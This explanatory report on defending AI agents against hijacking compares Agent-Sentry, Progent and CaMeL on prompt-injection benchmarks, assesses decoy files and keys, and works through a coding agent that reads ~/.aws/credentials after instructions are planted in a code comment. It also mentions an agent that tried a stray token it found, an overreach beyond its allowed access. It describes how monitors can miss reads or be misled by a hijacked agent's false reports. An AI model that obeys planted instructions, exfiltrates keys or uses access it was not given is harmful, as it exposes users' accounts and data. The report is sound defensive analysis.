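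One of their examples shows why the source matters. A user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but planted text contains an instruction to email someone called Lily. Other users have good reasons to email her. Progent's list of permitted recipients must either include Lily, which lets the attack through, or exclude her, which breaks the legitimate tasks. Agent-Sentry detects that her address came from an untrusted source and refers the decision to the language model, which blocks the email because the user didn't request one.

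Sequeira and colleagues tested the systems on their own new benchmark and on a combination of two older ones, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Agent-Sentry's results on the older tasks come from a version that had learned only from the new benchmark.

| System | New: attacks blocked | New: legitimate runs lost | Older: attacks blocked | Older: legitimate runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry | 96.8% | 3.6% | 90.9% | 35.6% |
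| Progent | 97.7% | 30.8% | 88.4% | 6.3% |
| CaMeL | Not tested | Not tested | 99.3% | 69.0% |

CaMeL blocked almost every attack but lost more than two-thirds of the legitimate work. It also took about 27 seconds per run, compared with about 4 for the other two. Progent lost far more legitimate runs on one benchmark than on the other.

Agent-Sentry did well on familiar work, but it lost about ten times as many legitimate runs on the older tasks, even though both benchmarks cover the same seven kinds of agent. The older benchmarks have only 126 legitimate runs, so the 35.6% is a rough figure. Sequeira and colleagues give two reasons for the greater loss. Many of the older requests tell the agent to take details from a document instead of stating them, which makes legitimate values look planted. Some runs also used tools in ways the system hadn't seen.

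Legitimate work can therefore fall outside limits learned from past runs simply because it is new, a weakness that user profiles share. If 2% of runs contained an attack, about 35% of the runs that Agent-Sentry blocked on familiar work would be real attacks, compared with only 5% on the older tasks. Written rules don't have to be learned from past runs, but someone has to predict what each task will need.

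Agent-Sentry has two other gaps. It checks only actions that change something or send something out, so an agent can read a secret file without triggering a check. It also relies partly on the agent to report where its arguments came from, and a hijacked agent might report this wrongly.

### Decoys

A decoy is a file, key or account that no legitimate task needs. A company might leave a file called `backup-keys` in an administrator's folder, put a fake key in it, and raise an alarm if anyone opens the file or tries the key. This requires no profile and works the same way whoever is using the account.

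Decoys suit human owners for the same reason that Ben Salem and Stolfo's search profiles do. An owner usually knows where things are, while a stranger has to search and may well open a file with a promising name.

An agent often behaves more like the stranger than the owner. It may start a session knowing little about the files and have to look around first, as Claude 4 did in every task in Oderinwale's data. If it searches a whole folder with a command such as `grep -r`, the command opens every file it can read there, including any decoys. The model may never see a decoy's contents if nothing in the file matches the search, but an alarm triggered by opening the file would still go off.

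An alarm on using the fake key should be much more precise, because an agent can't use the key just by searching a folder. The rates below are invented to show how much this could matter, assuming that an attacker hijacks one session in 10,000.

| Event that raises the alarm | Share of hijacked sessions | Share of harmless sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the decoy file | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
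| Trying the fake key | 30% | 0.001% | 75% |

The second alarm catches half as many hijackings, but its precision is more than 100 times as high. The best place for the decoy file depends on the same trade-off. A decoy inside the project folder is easier for a hijacked agent to find, but agents will also open it more often during ordinary searches. A decoy in a folder that the agent's tasks never involve would raise fewer false alarms.

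Some agents would try the key with no attacker involved, as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found. Suppose 0.1% of sessions involve serious overreach, the low end of the earlier estimate, and the agent tries a stray key in one in ten of those. Overreach would then set off this alarm in one session in 10,000, about three times as often as hijacking. An operator would probably want to know about both, and the agent couldn't delete a database with the fake key.

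Decoys can't help when the attacker needs only what the task already uses. An agent that pays into a false bank account listed on an invoice has no reason to look for keys. A thief who uses a stolen key on another computer never sees the decoy files on Alice's. The operator could reduce false alarms by telling the agent which files are decoys, but an attacker could then plant instructions for the agent to avoid them too.

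### A failing test and a set of cloud keys

Suppose Alice asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and it runs these commands:

```
pytest tests/test_upload.py      (fails with "access denied")
grep -rn "upload" src/
cat src/storage.py
cat ~/.aws/credentials
```

The last command reads a file that can hold access keys for Amazon's cloud services. The agent may be checking whether a wrong key caused the error, or it may be collecting the keys for an attacker who planted instructions in a comment in `storage.py`. The four commands are the same in both cases.

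| Method | Evidence from the last command | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| User profile with command names only | Another `cat` | No alarm |
| User profile with arguments | One unfamiliar file in a block of 100 commands | Probably no alarm |
| Profile of system-call order | The same calls as for `storage.py` | No alarm |
| Limit to the project folder | A file outside the folder | Refusal before the read |
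| Decoy | The opening of the file, if its keys are fake | Alarm |

Even if a uniqueness score treated the whole last line as a command that nobody had ever run, the line would add only 0.01 to the block's score, far short of the 2001 threshold of 0.2319. Detectors like those King and colleagues tested might notice the read, but they scored finished sessions, and the keys could be stolen before the session ended.

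The read triggers both the limit and the decoy, but neither shows which explanation is right. For the limit, this matters only if the task needs the keys. If the test has to contact cloud storage, confining the agent to the project folder would stop it from doing its job. Alice could instead create a key that opens one storage area of test data and expires after an hour, and put it in the folder. The agent could then finish the task, and a hijacker who obtained the key would get at most an hour's access to test data.

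This works only if the agent can't reach her real keys. If it can, its fifth command could be a `curl` request that sends them to another server. A rule that allows connections only to the test storage would block that request, but a user profile that scores commands in blocks of 100 couldn't flag it until the agent had run another 95.
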